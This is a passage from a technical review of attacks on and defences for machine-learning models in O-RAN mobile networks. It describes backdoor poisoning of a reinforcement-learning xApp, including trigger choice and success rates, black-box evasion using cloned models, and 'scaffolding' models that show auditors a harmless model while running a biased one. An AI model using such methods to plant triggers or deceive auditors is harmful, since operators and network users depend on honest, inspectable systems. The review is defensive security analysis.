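A supplier can corrupt an xApp before the operator installs it. In *How to Poison an xApp*, Lacava, Maxenti and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor in a model that divides 50 resource blocks among three slices. The model learned from 73 hours of measurements recorded on a network emulator, and its reward depended on how well each slice's allocation met its users' demand.

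A backdoor in a traffic classifier can link a trigger to a false label, but reinforcement learning has no labels, so the attacker links the trigger to a false reward instead. The attacker inserts the trigger into the measurements in a small share of the training examples and changes the reward in those examples to favour a chosen action. Here the action was to give the broadband slice only three blocks, the minimum.

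The team tested two triggers. One set the number of connected phones to 19 and a measure of the phones' spare transmission power to 15. Both values lie within the normal range but never occurred in the recordings. The other trigger used impossible values, such as a negative data rate, which a simple check could catch. The table gives the share of triggers that produced the chosen action with SleeperNets, an attack that adjusts the false rewards after a whole training episode, based on how it went.

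| Training data poisoned | Plausible trigger | Impossible trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 3% | 3% |
| 1% | 90% | 91% |
| 10% | 92% | 91% |
| 25% | 1% | 2% |

The attacker therefore loses nothing by choosing the less conspicuous trigger. Lacava and colleagues are unsure why heavy poisoning failed. The model may have learned to ignore the trigger, or it may have output the attacker's action so often, even without the trigger, that it was useless as a controller.

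TrojDRL, an older attack that changes rewards by a fixed amount, succeeded less than 1% of the time on average against an xApp with 21 possible actions. In *ORAN-DEFEND* (Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026), it succeeded every time against an xApp with only two, where the attacker poisoned about half of the training episodes. A backdoor method's failure on one xApp is therefore weak evidence that another xApp is safe.

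Lacava and colleagues then ran a poisoned xApp on a live emulated network while a phone downloaded data. When they activated the trigger after about 21 seconds, the broadband slice's allocation fell from around 30 blocks to three, and the phone's throughput fell by 87%. The allocation occasionally jumped back up because about one trigger in ten failed.

The amount of data waiting to be sent to the phone also fell by half, because the download used TCP, which sends data more slowly when the connection slows down. An xApp that estimates demand from the length of this queue could take the drop, which the wrong decision caused, as evidence that the phone needs less capacity, even though its user still wants the same download.

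A trigger can also resemble ordinary bad reception. Uddin and colleagues built a filter that keeps only the main patterns in normal measurements. It restored normal behaviour for all four backdoor methods when the trigger lay entirely outside those patterns. When the trigger imitated poor reception, with lower data rates and more errors, the filter recovered at most 22% of the lost reward for three of the four methods. An autoencoder trained on normal measurements recovered at least about 94%.

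Almost all of the loss in this study came from a penalty of 0.12 that the team subtracted for each harmful decision. Over 50 steps, with later steps counting slightly less, the penalty adds up to about 4.7. The reward under attack was −4.91 with the penalty and −0.16 without it. The team also used recorded measurements, so the losses don't measure damage to a network. The live test by Lacava and colleagues is much better evidence of what a backdoored xApp could do to users.

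### Would authentication stop these attacks?

Authentication between base stations, controllers and xApps would stop some of these attacks. Lacava and colleagues cite an experiment by Tseng and colleagues, who redirected a network's data to a malicious xApp because these components did not verify each other's identity. Authentication would not stop the other attacks, because it only confirms where data came from. The table shows which attacks it would stop, although none of these studies tested it as a defence.

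| Attack | Access it presumes | Effect of authenticating the interfaces |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming the sensing period or a slice | A transmitter in range, and a receiver that can detect acknowledgements or failure messages | None, because the base station reports what it really measured |
| Imitating a phone's radio signal | A transmitter and a receiver in range | None, but a cryptographic check of the subscriber's identity should stop it |
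| Altering shared data | An installed xApp with write access, full knowledge of the model and a jammer | None if the operator approved the xApp, but limits on what each xApp can write would help |
| Triggering a backdoor over E2 | Control of the model's training and the ability to change data on the link | Blocks the trigger but leaves the backdoor in place |
| Triggering a backdoor through the database | Control of the model's training and write access inside the controller | None if the attacker uses an approved xApp, but write limits would help |

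The designer of a backdoor might avoid the last two access requirements by choosing a trigger that phones can produce. The plausible trigger in *How to Poison an xApp* depended on the number of connected phones and on a value that phones report about themselves. Lacava and colleagues inserted these values into the data and did not test whether real devices could produce them. If devices could, the base station would measure the trigger correctly and send it to the xApp over an authenticated link.

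## Can explanations of a model's decisions reveal an attack?

Explanations can show that a model or its inputs have changed, but the two 2023 experiments behind this idea did not test whether defenders can use them to distinguish an attack from an ordinary change. Defenders are interested in explanations because accuracy is hard to monitor in a live network, where nobody knows the correct label for most traffic. An operator might notice without labels that a detector has begun to rely on different features. Sandeepa and colleagues proposed using explanations this way against both evasion and poisoning.

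### How SHAP divides the credit

Both experiments used SHAP, which borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Here the payoff is the model's output and the players are the features. SHAP measures a feature's contribution by how much the output changes when the feature's value is revealed. That change can depend on which other values are already known, so SHAP averages it over every order in which the values could be revealed.

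Suppose a detector gives each phone a bot score between 0 and 1, based on how many servers it contacts and how short its connections are. The average phone scores 0.10. One phone scores 0.40 if only the number of servers is known, 0.20 if only the connection length is known, and 0.90 if both are known.

| Order | Contribution of servers | Contribution of connection length |
|---|---|---|
| Servers first | 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30 | 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50 |
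| Connection length first | 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70 | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 |
| Average (the SHAP value) | 0.50 | 0.30 |

The two SHAP values add up to 0.80, which is the difference between this phone's score and the average.

For n features, the SHAP value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]

The sum covers every set S of features that excludes i, and f(S) is the output when only the features in S are known. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before i. A classifier with 22 features has about two million such sets for each feature, so software often estimates the result from a sample.

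A trained model also needs a value for every feature, including those the explanation treats as unknown. The explanation software usually fills these in with values from other recordings and averages the model's outputs. The mixed inputs may not resemble real traffic, and a dishonest supplier can exploit this.

### What changed in the 2023 experiments

After Sandeepa and colleagues altered all 103 test recordings with FGSM, the neural network's explanations for web browsing changed. The SHAP value of the UDP feature fell by about 16%, moving it from first to second place, while the TCP feature's value almost doubled.

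The team also compared a clean model with two poisoned ones. Randomly flipping half the labels changed the SHAP values of the top features considerably, but poisoning at the same rate with synthetic data left them almost unchanged. The synthetic data had probably changed the model very little, so the second result does not necessarily mean that SHAP failed.

Sandeepa and colleagues conclude that higher-impact attacks are easier to see in the explanations. This limits the method's value, since a simple accuracy test on trusted data would also reveal a high-impact poisoning attack. A warning would be more useful against a backdoor, but a backdoored model's explanations may look normal on clean data. The trigger's features might stand out in the explanation of an input that contains it, but the defender would first have to find such an input.

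In the Montimage study, Nguyen and colleagues explained model decisions on 50 randomly chosen malicious flows from each of three datasets. Flow duration was the most important feature in all three. In botnet detection, the numbers of packets that close or reset a TCP connection also mattered, which makes sense because some bots repeatedly reconnect to look like normal users. After targeted label flipping at a poisoning rate of 50%, duration was no longer the most important feature, and none of these TCP features remained among the top 20.

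The change is clear, but at that rate a fall in accuracy would also have revealed the attack. The team did not show explanations at lower rates, where an early warning would have been more useful.

Retraining can also change a model's explanations without any attack. When two features carry similar information, such as packet and byte counts, one model may rely mainly on packet counts and the next on byte counts. Training several models on clean data and comparing their explanations would show how much variation is normal, but neither team reports doing this.

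### Attack or ordinary change?

Evasion is harder to identify from explanations because it changes the input, not the model. For example, the two-feature classifier used earlier to explain FGSM computes the score 4x₁ − 3x₂ − 0.5. If both features average 0.5, the average score is zero and the SHAP values are 4(x₁ − 0.5) and −3(x₂ − 0.5). The attack moved the input from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.45, 0.55), which changes the SHAP values from 0.4 and 0.3 to −0.2 and −0.15. But an honest user whose traffic measures (0.45, 0.55) gets the same values, so SHAP can't distinguish that user from the attacker.

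Ordinary changes can affect the same features as the 2023 attack. For example, web browsers have moved much of their traffic from TCP to QUIC, a newer protocol that runs over UDP. That could change the SHAP values of both protocol features in a traffic classifier, and an operator could mistake the change for an attack.

A small number of evasive flows may also barely change feature importance. If importance is averaged over all recordings, the change is proportional to the share of altered traffic. When every recording was altered, the TCP feature's value roughly doubled. With 1% altered in the same way, it would rise by about 1%, and the UDP feature's value would fall by 0.16%. Sandeepa and colleagues acknowledge that the effect depends on how frequent the attacks are.

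Checking each explanation separately would avoid this dilution, but individual explanations vary widely even when no attacker is trying to evade detection. In *Feature Attribution in 5G Intrusion Detection*, the SHAP value of the mean packet size ranged from 1.05 to 8.28 for floods of TCP connection requests that a detector had caught.

Explaining every flow would also take a lot of computation. In the same study, SHAP took about 0.032 seconds per alert on one dataset, even with a fast version designed for decision trees. At 500 flows per second, the rate that Liu, Zhao and colleagues give for a single data-centre server, explaining one second of traffic would take 16 seconds.

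Neither 2023 experiment reports a false-alarm rate or compares SHAP with a simpler test for drift. A simpler test could compare this week's distribution of each feature with last month's, or track how often the model outputs each label. Like SHAP, these tests don't need correct labels, and they take much less computation. SHAP might still have an advantage, because it gives more weight to the features that the model relies on and could ignore harmless drift in the others.

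A fair comparison would first adjust both methods to give the same number of false alarms on several weeks of attack-free traffic. The experimenters would then add a growing share of evasive flows and record the share at which each method first raised an alarm.

### Finding poisoned participants

Explanations are better suited to federated learning because the server can run every participant's model on the same reference data. Any differences between the explanations then come from the models, not the inputs.

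Senevirathna and colleagues (2025) examined whether differential privacy, which adds random noise to limit what a model reveals about any individual's data, would hide a poisoned participant. Strong noise reduced performance on images of handwritten digits by up to 70%. Poisoned participants could still be detected with SHAP and t-SNE, a method that plots complex data as points in two dimensions and tries to keep similar items close together.

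A participant can stand apart on a t-SNE plot without being malicious. Sandeepa, Senevirathna and colleagues plotted the models of ten participants, with no poisoning, in *Navigating Explainable Privacy in Federated Learning*. Each participant's data came mostly from one class. On the digit images, the participants formed separate clusters in the first round, and these tended to merge in later rounds. Noise added for privacy scattered the clusters, and how clear they looked also depended on the t-SNE setting that balances local and global patterns.

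An automatic defence therefore needs a rule for how much difference is too much. *SHERPA* (Sandeepa, Siniarski and colleagues, 2025) presents an explanation-based defence against poisoning in federated learning. According to *FedLAD* (2025), this defence combines a clustering algorithm with a scoring mechanism designed to be less sensitive to differences between datasets.

*Zero-Trust Agentic Federated Learning for Secure IIoT Defense Systems* (2025) uses the stability of each participant's SHAP values between rounds to identify malicious participants. Their average stability score was 0.42, compared with 0.89 for honest participants. A threshold two standard deviations below the mean separated the two groups.

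That threshold could fail if there were more attackers. Suppose every honest participant scores 0.89, every malicious one scores 0.42, and the server calculates the mean and standard deviation from all of them. When 10% are malicious, the threshold is 0.56 and catches them all. When 30% are malicious, their low scores pull the threshold down to 0.32 and it catches none. Calculating the threshold from honest participants alone would solve this, but the server would first have to identify them.

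### Explanations as a guide for attackers

Explanations can also show an attacker which inputs to change, as Nguyen and colleagues warn. *DEEXP* (Moghadas Gholian, Fiandrino and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated how useful this information could be to an attacker targeting models that forecast mobile traffic. Operators use such forecasts to decide how much capacity to reserve. If a forecast is too high, they waste capacity, and if it is too low, they may break their service agreements.

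The researchers used traffic records from Milan and another large European city. Each model predicted the next ten minutes of traffic in the central cell of a five-by-five grid from the last three measurements in all 25 cells. An explanation method ranked the cells by their influence on the forecast. The researchers then added traffic to one highly ranked cell and measured the increase in error. To cause forecasts that were too low, they chose the cell with the lowest relevance score.

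Among the worst-affected tenth of the models, adding up to 10% more traffic increased the error by as much as 100%, and adding about 20% increased it by 250%. The most influential cells were not consistently the busiest or the quietest, so an attacker could not have found them from traffic volumes alone.

The attack's success depended heavily on the explanation method. Grad-CAM, which uses the model's gradients, worked best when the team added little traffic. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces an output back through the network, was often better at finding cells where a lot of extra traffic would make the forecast too high. SHAP and LIME, which fits a simple model around a single decision, did no better than choosing cells at random. An attacker using the method from the 2023 detection experiments would therefore have gained nothing from it here.

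The results only partly support the claim in the paper's introduction that attacking the single most relevant cell did more damage than standard white-box attacks. FGSM, a white-box attack that spread the added traffic over several cells, was one of the two attacks that caused the highest overall error in every setting. The other was an exhaustive search that tried every cell in turn, which would be impossible during a live attack. FGSM was poor at making forecasts too low, so choosing a single cell had an advantage there.

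In the scenario Moghadas Gholian and colleagues describe, the attacker controls infected phones or other devices but does not see the explanations, so they would hit an influential cell only by chance. To choose one deliberately with the two successful methods, the attacker would need access to the model's internals or a substitute model that relied on the same cells. The experiments did not test a substitute model.

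The team's proposed countermeasure also raises the alarm without using explanations, through a drift detector that checks for a significant drop in the forecasts' accuracy. This is practical for forecasting because the true traffic volume becomes available ten minutes later, whereas the correct labels for a traffic classifier are rarely available so soon.

### Explanations that hide the real rule

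A malicious supplier can build a model that produces false explanations. The poster *Deceiving Post-hoc Explainable AI (XAI) Methods in Network Intrusion Detection*, by Senevirathna, Siniarski and colleagues, describes such an attack on intrusion detectors, called scaffolding. It exploits the artificial inputs that SHAP and LIME create when they treat a model as a black box.

The supplier hides two models behind one interface, along with a classifier that detects artificial inputs. The classifier sends real traffic to a biased model, which might favour the supplier's partners or block a competitor, and artificial inputs to an accurate, harmless one. In the bot-score example, SHAP estimates the output when only the number of servers is known by combining that number with connection lengths from other phones. If the hidden classifier detects that the combination is artificial, the auditor receives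 the harmless model's output, and the explanation describes that model instead of the one used on real traffic.

The proposed check sends the system real and artificial data separately and measures how much the two sets of outputs differ. An unaffected model may also behave differently on artificial data, so an auditor has to decide how large a difference is suspicious. The poster left this threshold for future work. The 2024 paper of the same title reports that the check identified an affected model with extremely high confidence. The tests used NSL-KDD, a standard intrusion-detection dataset, and then a simulation on 5G data.

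Attackers can also manipulate explanations in ways other than scaffolding. *Explainable but Vulnerable* (2025) examined six kinds of attack on SHAP, LIME and a gradient-based method in security tasks that included intrusion detection. An operator who uses explanations to detect attacks therefore has to protect the explanations as well as the model.

### Explanations based on logic

Logic-based methods avoid SHAP's averaging by searching for a minimal set of feature values that guarantees the model's decision, whatever the values of the other features. *Feature Attribution in 5G Intrusion Detection* compared SHAP with one such method, VoTE-XAI, which works on ensembles of decision trees. VoTE-XAI starts with all the feature values behind a decision and tries to remove them one at a time, keeping a value only if the decision could change without it.

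If a detector flags a phone only when it both contacts many servers and has short connections, the minimal explanation contains both facts. If either fact alone is enough, there are two minimal explanations with one fact each.

The study trained XGBoost detectors on three datasets of attacks on 5G or 4G networks, then explained 268 correctly detected attacks. The table gives the number of features per explanation and the average time to produce one. The times come from a larger sample of 1,200 alerts per dataset.

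| Dataset | Features available | SHAP: features used | VoTE-XAI: features used | SHAP: time | VoTE-XAI: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floods and scans | 92 | 20–25 | 6–15 | 0.032 s | 0.002 s |
| Attacks on 4G/5G signalling | 478 | 59–90 | 27–41 | 0.034 s | 0.0017 s |
| Attacks on PFCP | 83 | 16–20 | 4–6 | 0.030 s | 0.001 s |

Shorter explanations are easier for an analyst to check, but the comparison counted every feature with a positive SHAP value, however small. Finding every minimal explanation takes much longer than finding one. Finding them all took up to nine seconds per alert on the first dataset and about 17 hours for an average attack type on the second.

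The study also found VoTE-XAI more stable, meaning that it selected similar features for attacks of the same type. But the study measured stability for SHAP by how much a feature's value varied, and for VoTE-XAI by how often the feature appeared. A feature that mattered a lot in one flow and only slightly in another could therefore look unstable under SHAP and perfectly stable under VoTE-XAI.

VoTE-XAI and SHAP often disagreed about which features mattered. In one kind of port scan, the total number of bytes appeared in about 92% of VoTE-XAI's explanations but had an average SHAP value close to zero. Both results can be correct, because a feature may be needed to guarantee a decision without moving the score much on average. *Evaluating The Explainability of Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2024) also found that explanation methods conflicted for most of the neural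 detectors it examined. An operator who monitors explanations for signs of attack could therefore get different warnings from different methods.

VoTE-XAI's explanations are logically guaranteed to describe the model accurately, even if the model is poisoned. This guarantee does not make VoTE-XAI an attack detector. The study tested no adversarial inputs and explained only alerts. A successful evasion raises no alert, so an operator who explained only alerts would never examine it.

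Explanations may be more useful for examining alerts and checking a detector before deployment. The explanations of the first detector's 37 false alarms lacked some of the connection-setup and routing features that appeared in explanations of real attacks. An analyst might use this difference to give similar alerts lower priority.

Both methods also ranked the flow's sequence number among the most important features in that dataset. If this number only reflects the order in which software recorded the flows, the detector has learned a quirk of the recordings and could fail on live traffic, even if it scored well in the test.

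## Which defences hold up, and what do they cost?

No known defence stops every resilience attack. *Network Intrusion Detection* (2025), a review of the field, concludes that nobody has found a fundamental solution to adversarial attacks on intrusion detectors. Some defences stop particular attackers, and several of those that need the fewest resources limit who can change the model's data, without changing the model itself.

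### Authenticated links and vetted applications

Encryption and authentication on most O-RAN links prevent a receiver from accepting measurements that an attacker has altered on their way to a model. According to O-RAN ALLIANCE (2026), its specifications protect E2, the link between base stations and the near-real-time RIC, with IPsec. Most other links use TLS, the protocol that secures web traffic. The main exception is the fronthaul, which connects an antenna's radio unit to the rest of the base station. Encrypting its control and timing messages is optional.

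Villa and colleagues report that IPsec adds 57 bytes to each packet on E2 and takes time to encrypt it. The added bytes make a full 1,500-byte packet about 4% larger, but a 100-byte measurement report more than 50% larger.

None of this stops an approved application from misbehaving. The risk is growing because, as Uddin and colleagues point out, few operators can afford to train the best reinforcement-learning models themselves, so many will buy xApps with pretrained models.

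*Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* (Gajjar, Khoja and colleagues, 2025) describes how O-RAN vets these applications. The supplier submits the application with its credentials, and the platform checks that nobody has tampered with the package. The application then receives a certificate, and access rules limit which data it can read or change. These checks establish where the application came from, but not what it will do. Malicious code can lie dormant until after approval, and most controllers don't monitor behaviour afterwards. An operator may also grant write access to an application that only needs to read.

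The team tested what an approved application could do without knowing its target's internals. The application reads the target's inputs and decisions, trains a clone of the model on them, and computes changes that fool the clone. One target was an rApp (an application on the slower, non-real-time RIC) that switches cells off to save power. The table compares an attack that uses the target model directly with one that uses the clone that worked best at the largest change.

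| Largest change to each input | Chosen action, full knowledge | Chosen action, clone | Any wrong action, full knowledge | Any wrong action, clone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 19% | 15% | 33% | 25% |
| 0.2 | 41% | 11% | 66% | 35% |
| 0.3 | 52% | 21% | 79% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 79% | 69% | 95% | 90% |

Each input is the share of a cell's capacity in use. If the inputs run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.5 is half the range, and comparing the input with the cell's recent load might expose it. In an emulated network, the attack switched off two of six extra-capacity cells at a busy time, and throughput dropped sharply.

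Read-only access would have prevented the last step, because the attacker needs write access to save the altered inputs. Gajjar and colleagues also recommend monitoring the shared data and each application's behaviour, but left testing these measures for later work. *Towards a Multi-Layer Defence Framework for Securing Near-Real-Time Operations in Open RAN* (2025) notes that existing security xApps mostly look for malicious phones and do little to protect other xApps. *Zero-Trust Strategies for O-RAN Cellular Networks* (2025) finds gaps in how operators procure and approve external applications.

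An operator can also test a supplied model for backdoors before installing it. *Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) does this without access to the model's internals or training data. It runs the model in a simulator and searches a tree of possible event sequences for ones that make the model's reward collapse, concentrating on the most promising branches. In simulated O-RAN networks with well-hidden triggers, it raised the detection rate by more than 61 percentage points.

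The search treats any sequence that leads to a very low reward as a trigger, so it may also flag an untampered model with an ordinary weakness. An operator would probably want to know about that weakness too. The method's main limitation is that it needs a simulator realistic enough to reproduce the trigger.

### Checks on training data

Filters remove suspected poisoned examples before training, typically those that lie far from others with the same label or whose labels differ from those of their nearest neighbours. An attacker can adapt by adding traffic that looks normal and has the correct label. Severi and colleagues planted their backdoor this way, and an isolation forest found almost none of the poisoned examples.

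Deep Partition Aggregation accepts that some poison will get through and limits the influence of each example. It divides the training data into k parts, trains a separate model on each, and lets the models vote. An example's content alone determines which part it goes into, so one added example can corrupt only one model. Each corrupted model can reduce the winning answer's lead by at most two votes. If the lead is m, the answer is therefore safe against r added examples whenever

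2r < m

For example, if 15 models vote 11 to 4, the lead is seven and the answer survives any three poisoned examples.

Losada, Luo-Chen and colleagues (2026) measured this defence's energy use in *The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks*. They trained ResNet-32, an image-recognition model, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small pictures in ten classes, and poisoned between 5% and 40% of the data. The experiment used no data from cellular networks, despite the paper's title.

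With 15 partitions, accuracy stayed around 80%. The attack made the system misclassify fewer than 1% of the targeted images at poisoning rates of 15% or lower, but 28% at 40%.

The mathematical guarantee doesn't explain this protection, because even a unanimous vote of 15 models is guaranteed to be safe against only seven added examples, and 5% of the 50,000 training pictures is 2,500. The result also covers only one attack, and poison designed to mislead a majority of the models might do more damage.

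Using 500 partitions instead of 15 increased energy use by over 200 watt-hours, or more than 10%. It also cut accuracy to about 50%, because each model had only about 100 pictures to learn from. The share of poisoned data had no clear effect on energy use.

Two hundred watt-hours is a small amount of energy for an operator. Equipment drawing 1,000 watts uses that much in 12 minutes, and using this extra energy every day for a year would add up to 73 kilowatt-hours per model. However, the study gives no energy figure for training a single undefended model, so it measures the extra energy needed for more partitions, not the energy needed to add the defence in the first place.

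Running time may matter more than energy. Losada and colleagues did not test the defence against the controller's time limits, but they note that each model in the vote adds running time. The near-real-time RIC has between 10 milliseconds and one second for each loop. Chiejina and colleagues timed one loop at 56 milliseconds, of which the model took about two. Running 15 such models one after another would lengthen that loop to about 84 milliseconds, which is acceptable for many tasks. Running 500 would take about a second for the models alone.

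Attackers face the same limits. With one method, Gajjar and colleagues needed almost 30 minutes to compute separate changes for 500 inputs, or about 3.6 seconds each. They avoided the delay by computing in advance a single change that works on many inputs. Against an interference-detecting xApp, the single change did more damage than tailored changes, which sometimes arrived too late.

### Features the attacker cannot easily change

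Limiting which features an attacker can change can stop an attack, as the two-feature classifier used earlier to explain FGSM shows. Changing both features by 0.15 lowered the score from 0.7 to −0.35 and flipped the decision. An attacker who can change only the second feature by the same amount can lower the score only to 0.25, which doesn't change the decision. An operator can therefore remove features that outsiders control, or choose ones set inside the network, like those that protected the slice-assignment model in *Wild Networks*.

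In a 2025 study, Senevirathna and colleagues removed features from a malware detector called MalDoc. The detector's resistance to evasion improved by 10% to 80%, while it lost less than 0.7% of its utility (performance measures such as accuracy).

Removing features has very little downside, but the benefit varies widely. If an attack originally succeeded half the time, a 10% reduction in its success rate would leave it at 45%, while an 80% reduction would leave it at 10%. An operator would need to know which attacks fell at each end of the range. An attacker can also target the remaining features, so a fair test must use a new attack designed for the reduced model.

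Removing features does little harm to accuracy only when the remaining features carry the same information. This was evidently true of the malware detector. In the NetGuise tests, using only packet direction stopped the attack but made the traffic classifier nearly useless, because packet direction could not replace the information in the removed features.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training changes what the model learns. Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the loss L small on the training examples. Adversarial training makes it small on the worst altered version of each example:

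minimise over θ: Σ max L(θ; x′, y), with x′ in A(x)

The sum covers all training examples x with correct labels y, and A(x) is the set of altered versions of x that the defender expects an attacker could produce. The training software repeatedly searches this set for an input that fools the current model, then adjusts the model to classify it correctly. The search adds much computation during training but none when the trained model runs.

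The choice of A(x) determines which attacks the model learns to resist. Many experiments let each feature change by up to a fixed amount, which is easy to compute but represents real traffic poorly. Suppose A(x) lets each feature of the five-packet exchange used earlier change by up to 10%. It would then include a mean packet size of 880 bytes, a duration of 1.8 seconds and a rate of 2,000 bytes per second, which is impossible because it would require 4.09 packets.

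The same set leaves out an easy attack. Inserting a 200-byte dummy packet lowers the mean packet size from 800 to 700 bytes, a change of 12.5%. The model would learn to handle impossible traffic, perhaps becoming less accurate on ordinary traffic, but would not be prepared for a change that any phone could make.

A(x) is better defined by changes to the packets themselves. If p is the original packet sequence and φ computes the features, A(x) should contain φ(T(p)) for every change T the attacker can make. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) credits Pierazzi and colleagues with four constraints on such changes: the attacker must have the means to make them, the altered traffic must still do its job, the changes must survive the detector's preprocessing, and the result must look plausible. Liu, Zhao and colleagues recommend this kind of training against NetMasquerade.

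Nguyen and colleagues claim that adversarial training made the Montimage detector more robust, based on the synthetic data described earlier. Their procedure did not search for flows that the model misjudged, so it lacked the step that defines adversarial training, the maximum in the formula. It is closer to data augmentation, which enlarges a training set with similar examples.

All three of the paper's attacks were poisoning attacks, and its test data contained no evasive flows, so unchanged accuracy on that data can't show whether a detector resists evasion. Two detectors could both score 97% on it, and an evasion attack could then reduce one to 90% and the other to 40%. The paper's text says only that the result "could suggest" greater robustness, but its highlighted conclusion calls the method effective.

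Gajjar and colleagues tested adversarial training against evasion on an xApp that looks for interference in spectrograms. They made seven altered versions of each of 1,500 training samples, varying the size of the change, and trained on all 12,000 samples. They compared this with defensive distillation, in which a second model learns from the first one's probabilities instead of the original labels. Distillation smooths the model's decision boundary and makes its gradients less useful to an attacker.

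Distillation restored accuracy to over 90% in an earlier study by Chiejina and colleagues, according to Losada and colleagues. But an attacker can clone the distilled model and use the clone's gradients instead. Gajjar and colleagues had to increase the average size of their changes by only 0.05 to overcome distillation. They had to increase it by 0.16 against adversarial training, but the attack still succeeded once the average change reached 0.35.

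Adversarial training made the attack easier to notice but did not prevent it. In a similar test on the power-saving rApp, the defender trained on changes computed with the same type of clone the attacker used. A real defender might not have that advantage. Repeated retraining also weakened NetGuise without stopping it.

Resisting altered attacks is also different from recognising new ones. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) measured both abilities in intrusion detectors, and tested recognition of new attacks by leaving a whole family of attacks out of training. It suggests that adversarial training could improve resistance to altered attacks, but that recognising new ones would need other methods.

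### Certified robustness

A certified defence gives a mathematical guarantee that no change below a certain size will alter a decision, however clever the attacker is. The most common method, randomized smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of an input and returns the model's most frequent answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the most frequent answer has probability p₁ and the runner-up has p₂, the decision is safe within a distance of

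R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With σ = 0.25, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the distance is about 0.32. More noise can increase the guaranteed distance, but it makes the model less accurate.

The guarantee holds only for the kind of change it covers, which is why NetMasquerade could evade BARS by inserting packets. NetMasquerade made at most ten insertions or delays per flow, so a guarantee covering any ten such changes would have stopped it on every flow the detector could certify. But such a guarantee requires the model to give the same label to a wide range of traffic, some of which may belong to another class.

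Smoothing also adds running time. If a model needs two milliseconds per input, processing 100 noisy copies in sequence takes 200 milliseconds. Gajjar and colleagues tested only defences that add no running time, which ruled out smoothing.

For tree ensembles, a solver can determine exactly whether any allowed change will fool the model. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* did this for up to 200 flows per attack family. It required altered flows to satisfy eight arithmetic relations between features, but some of them may still not match any real packet sequence. It tested neural networks with attacks that may have missed weaknesses, so those models could be less robust than they appeared.

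### Combining federated updates

The median and the trimmed mean limit the effect of extreme updates, but not of smaller ones that resemble honest participants' updates. Both methods also require more honest participants than malicious ones. For example, if three of five participants are malicious, they control the median.

Ignoring extreme updates can also discard useful information. Suppose five parts of a network train a shared detector and only one has encountered a new bot. Its update would raise a parameter by 5, while the others would leave it unchanged. Averaging the updates would raise the parameter by 1, but taking the median leaves it unchanged, so the detector learns nothing about the bot.

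Privacy measures can make the problem harder. *Decentralised Robust Security Analytics Enablers* (Argyriou and Karamatskou, 2024) describes a European project's plans for federated attack detection with data modelled on the NWDAF's. It considers multiparty computation, which lets participants compute a combined result without revealing their individual contributions. A server that can't see individual updates can't just discard a suspicious one. It would have to compute the median inside the protected calculation, which takes more work. The project also planned to use adversarial training.

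### Falling back on rules or people

A simple rule can check a model's decision before the network carries it out. For example, a rule against switching off cells at busy times would have blocked the attack on the power-saving rApp, provided its load figures came from a source that the malicious application couldn't alter. If the rule had used the same falsified data as the model, it would have allowed the cells to be switched off.

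A network can also stop using a model's output. In the experiment by Chiejina and colleagues, the base station could instead adapt its encoding to the radio conditions at all times, without relying on a classifier to identify when the channel was clean. Misleading the classifier would then have no effect, but phones would lose the extra speed it was meant to provide. If the network fell back only after an alarm, an attacker could raise false alarms to keep it in the slower mode. None of these studies tested a fallback against such an attacker.

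Human review is impossible inside a control loop that lasts less than a second. It is better suited to infrequent decisions with lasting effects, such as installing a new model or disconnecting a subscriber. Even then, there can be too many alarms to review. A detector that classifies 500 flows per second and wrongly flags one in a thousand produces 43,200 false alarms a day. Reviewing them at one minute each would take 720 hours. Grouping alarms by phone would reduce the work, but an attacker with many devices could increase it again.

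### What standards and law require

The O-RAN ALLIANCE has the most specific requirements for these models. Its 2026 list of mandatory AI security measures includes protecting models from tampering, controlling where data comes from, preventing data poisoning, adversarial training, distillation, and combining several models. The list doesn't specify how much resistance these measures must provide, so a supplier could use distillation as required and still have a model that is vulnerable to the cloning attack.

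The list also requires suppliers to disguise the energy use and response time of AI systems. This could matter because, as Losada and colleagues explain, a defence may have a recognisable pattern of energy use that would reveal to an attacker which defence is running and help them choose a different attack.

O-RAN ALLIANCE (2025) also reports that the near-real-time RIC must validate inputs arriving over E2. Validation would probably catch the impossible backdoor trigger that Lacava and colleagues tested but miss the plausible one, which worked just as well.

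O-RAN ALLIANCE's *59 New or Updated O-RAN Technical Documents Released since March 2026* (2026) includes version 15 of the security requirements and the organisation's first security certification scheme, which covers radio units. The next planned schemes cover the unit that handles real-time radio processing and the management software, but not the near-real-time RIC, where xApps run. The announcement also rates the specifications as "Initial" on a US government scale for zero trust, the principle of verifying every request, even those from inside the network.

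These specifications bind suppliers mainly through operators' contracts. ETSI, a European standards body, also publishes them, which makes them easier for regulators and buyers to cite. ETSI's *O-RAN Security Requirements and Controls Specifications* (2025) reproduces version 9.1, so it lacks the later additions.

ETSI's standard EN 304 223 is a separate baseline for securing AI in any industry. Its 13 principles cover an AI system's life from design to retirement, and following them is voluntary unless a contract or regulator requires it. 3GPP has no binding security rules for 6G yet, because its first 6G specifications will come with Release 21.

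Article 15 of the EU's AI Act legally requires providers of high-risk AI systems to make them accurate, robust and secure, and to address data poisoning and adversarial examples where appropriate. This requirement was originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing that date to December 2027 at the latest, so the date in force depends on the amended text.

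Most models that classify traffic, detect intrusions or allocate radio capacity probably fall outside Article 15. The Act treats AI as high-risk when it is a safety component in the operation of critical digital infrastructure, which includes public mobile networks. But its recitals describe a safety component as something that directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity or people's health and safety, such as a fire-alarm controller in a data centre. They also exclude components used only for cybersecurity, so an intrusion detector would normally be exempt.
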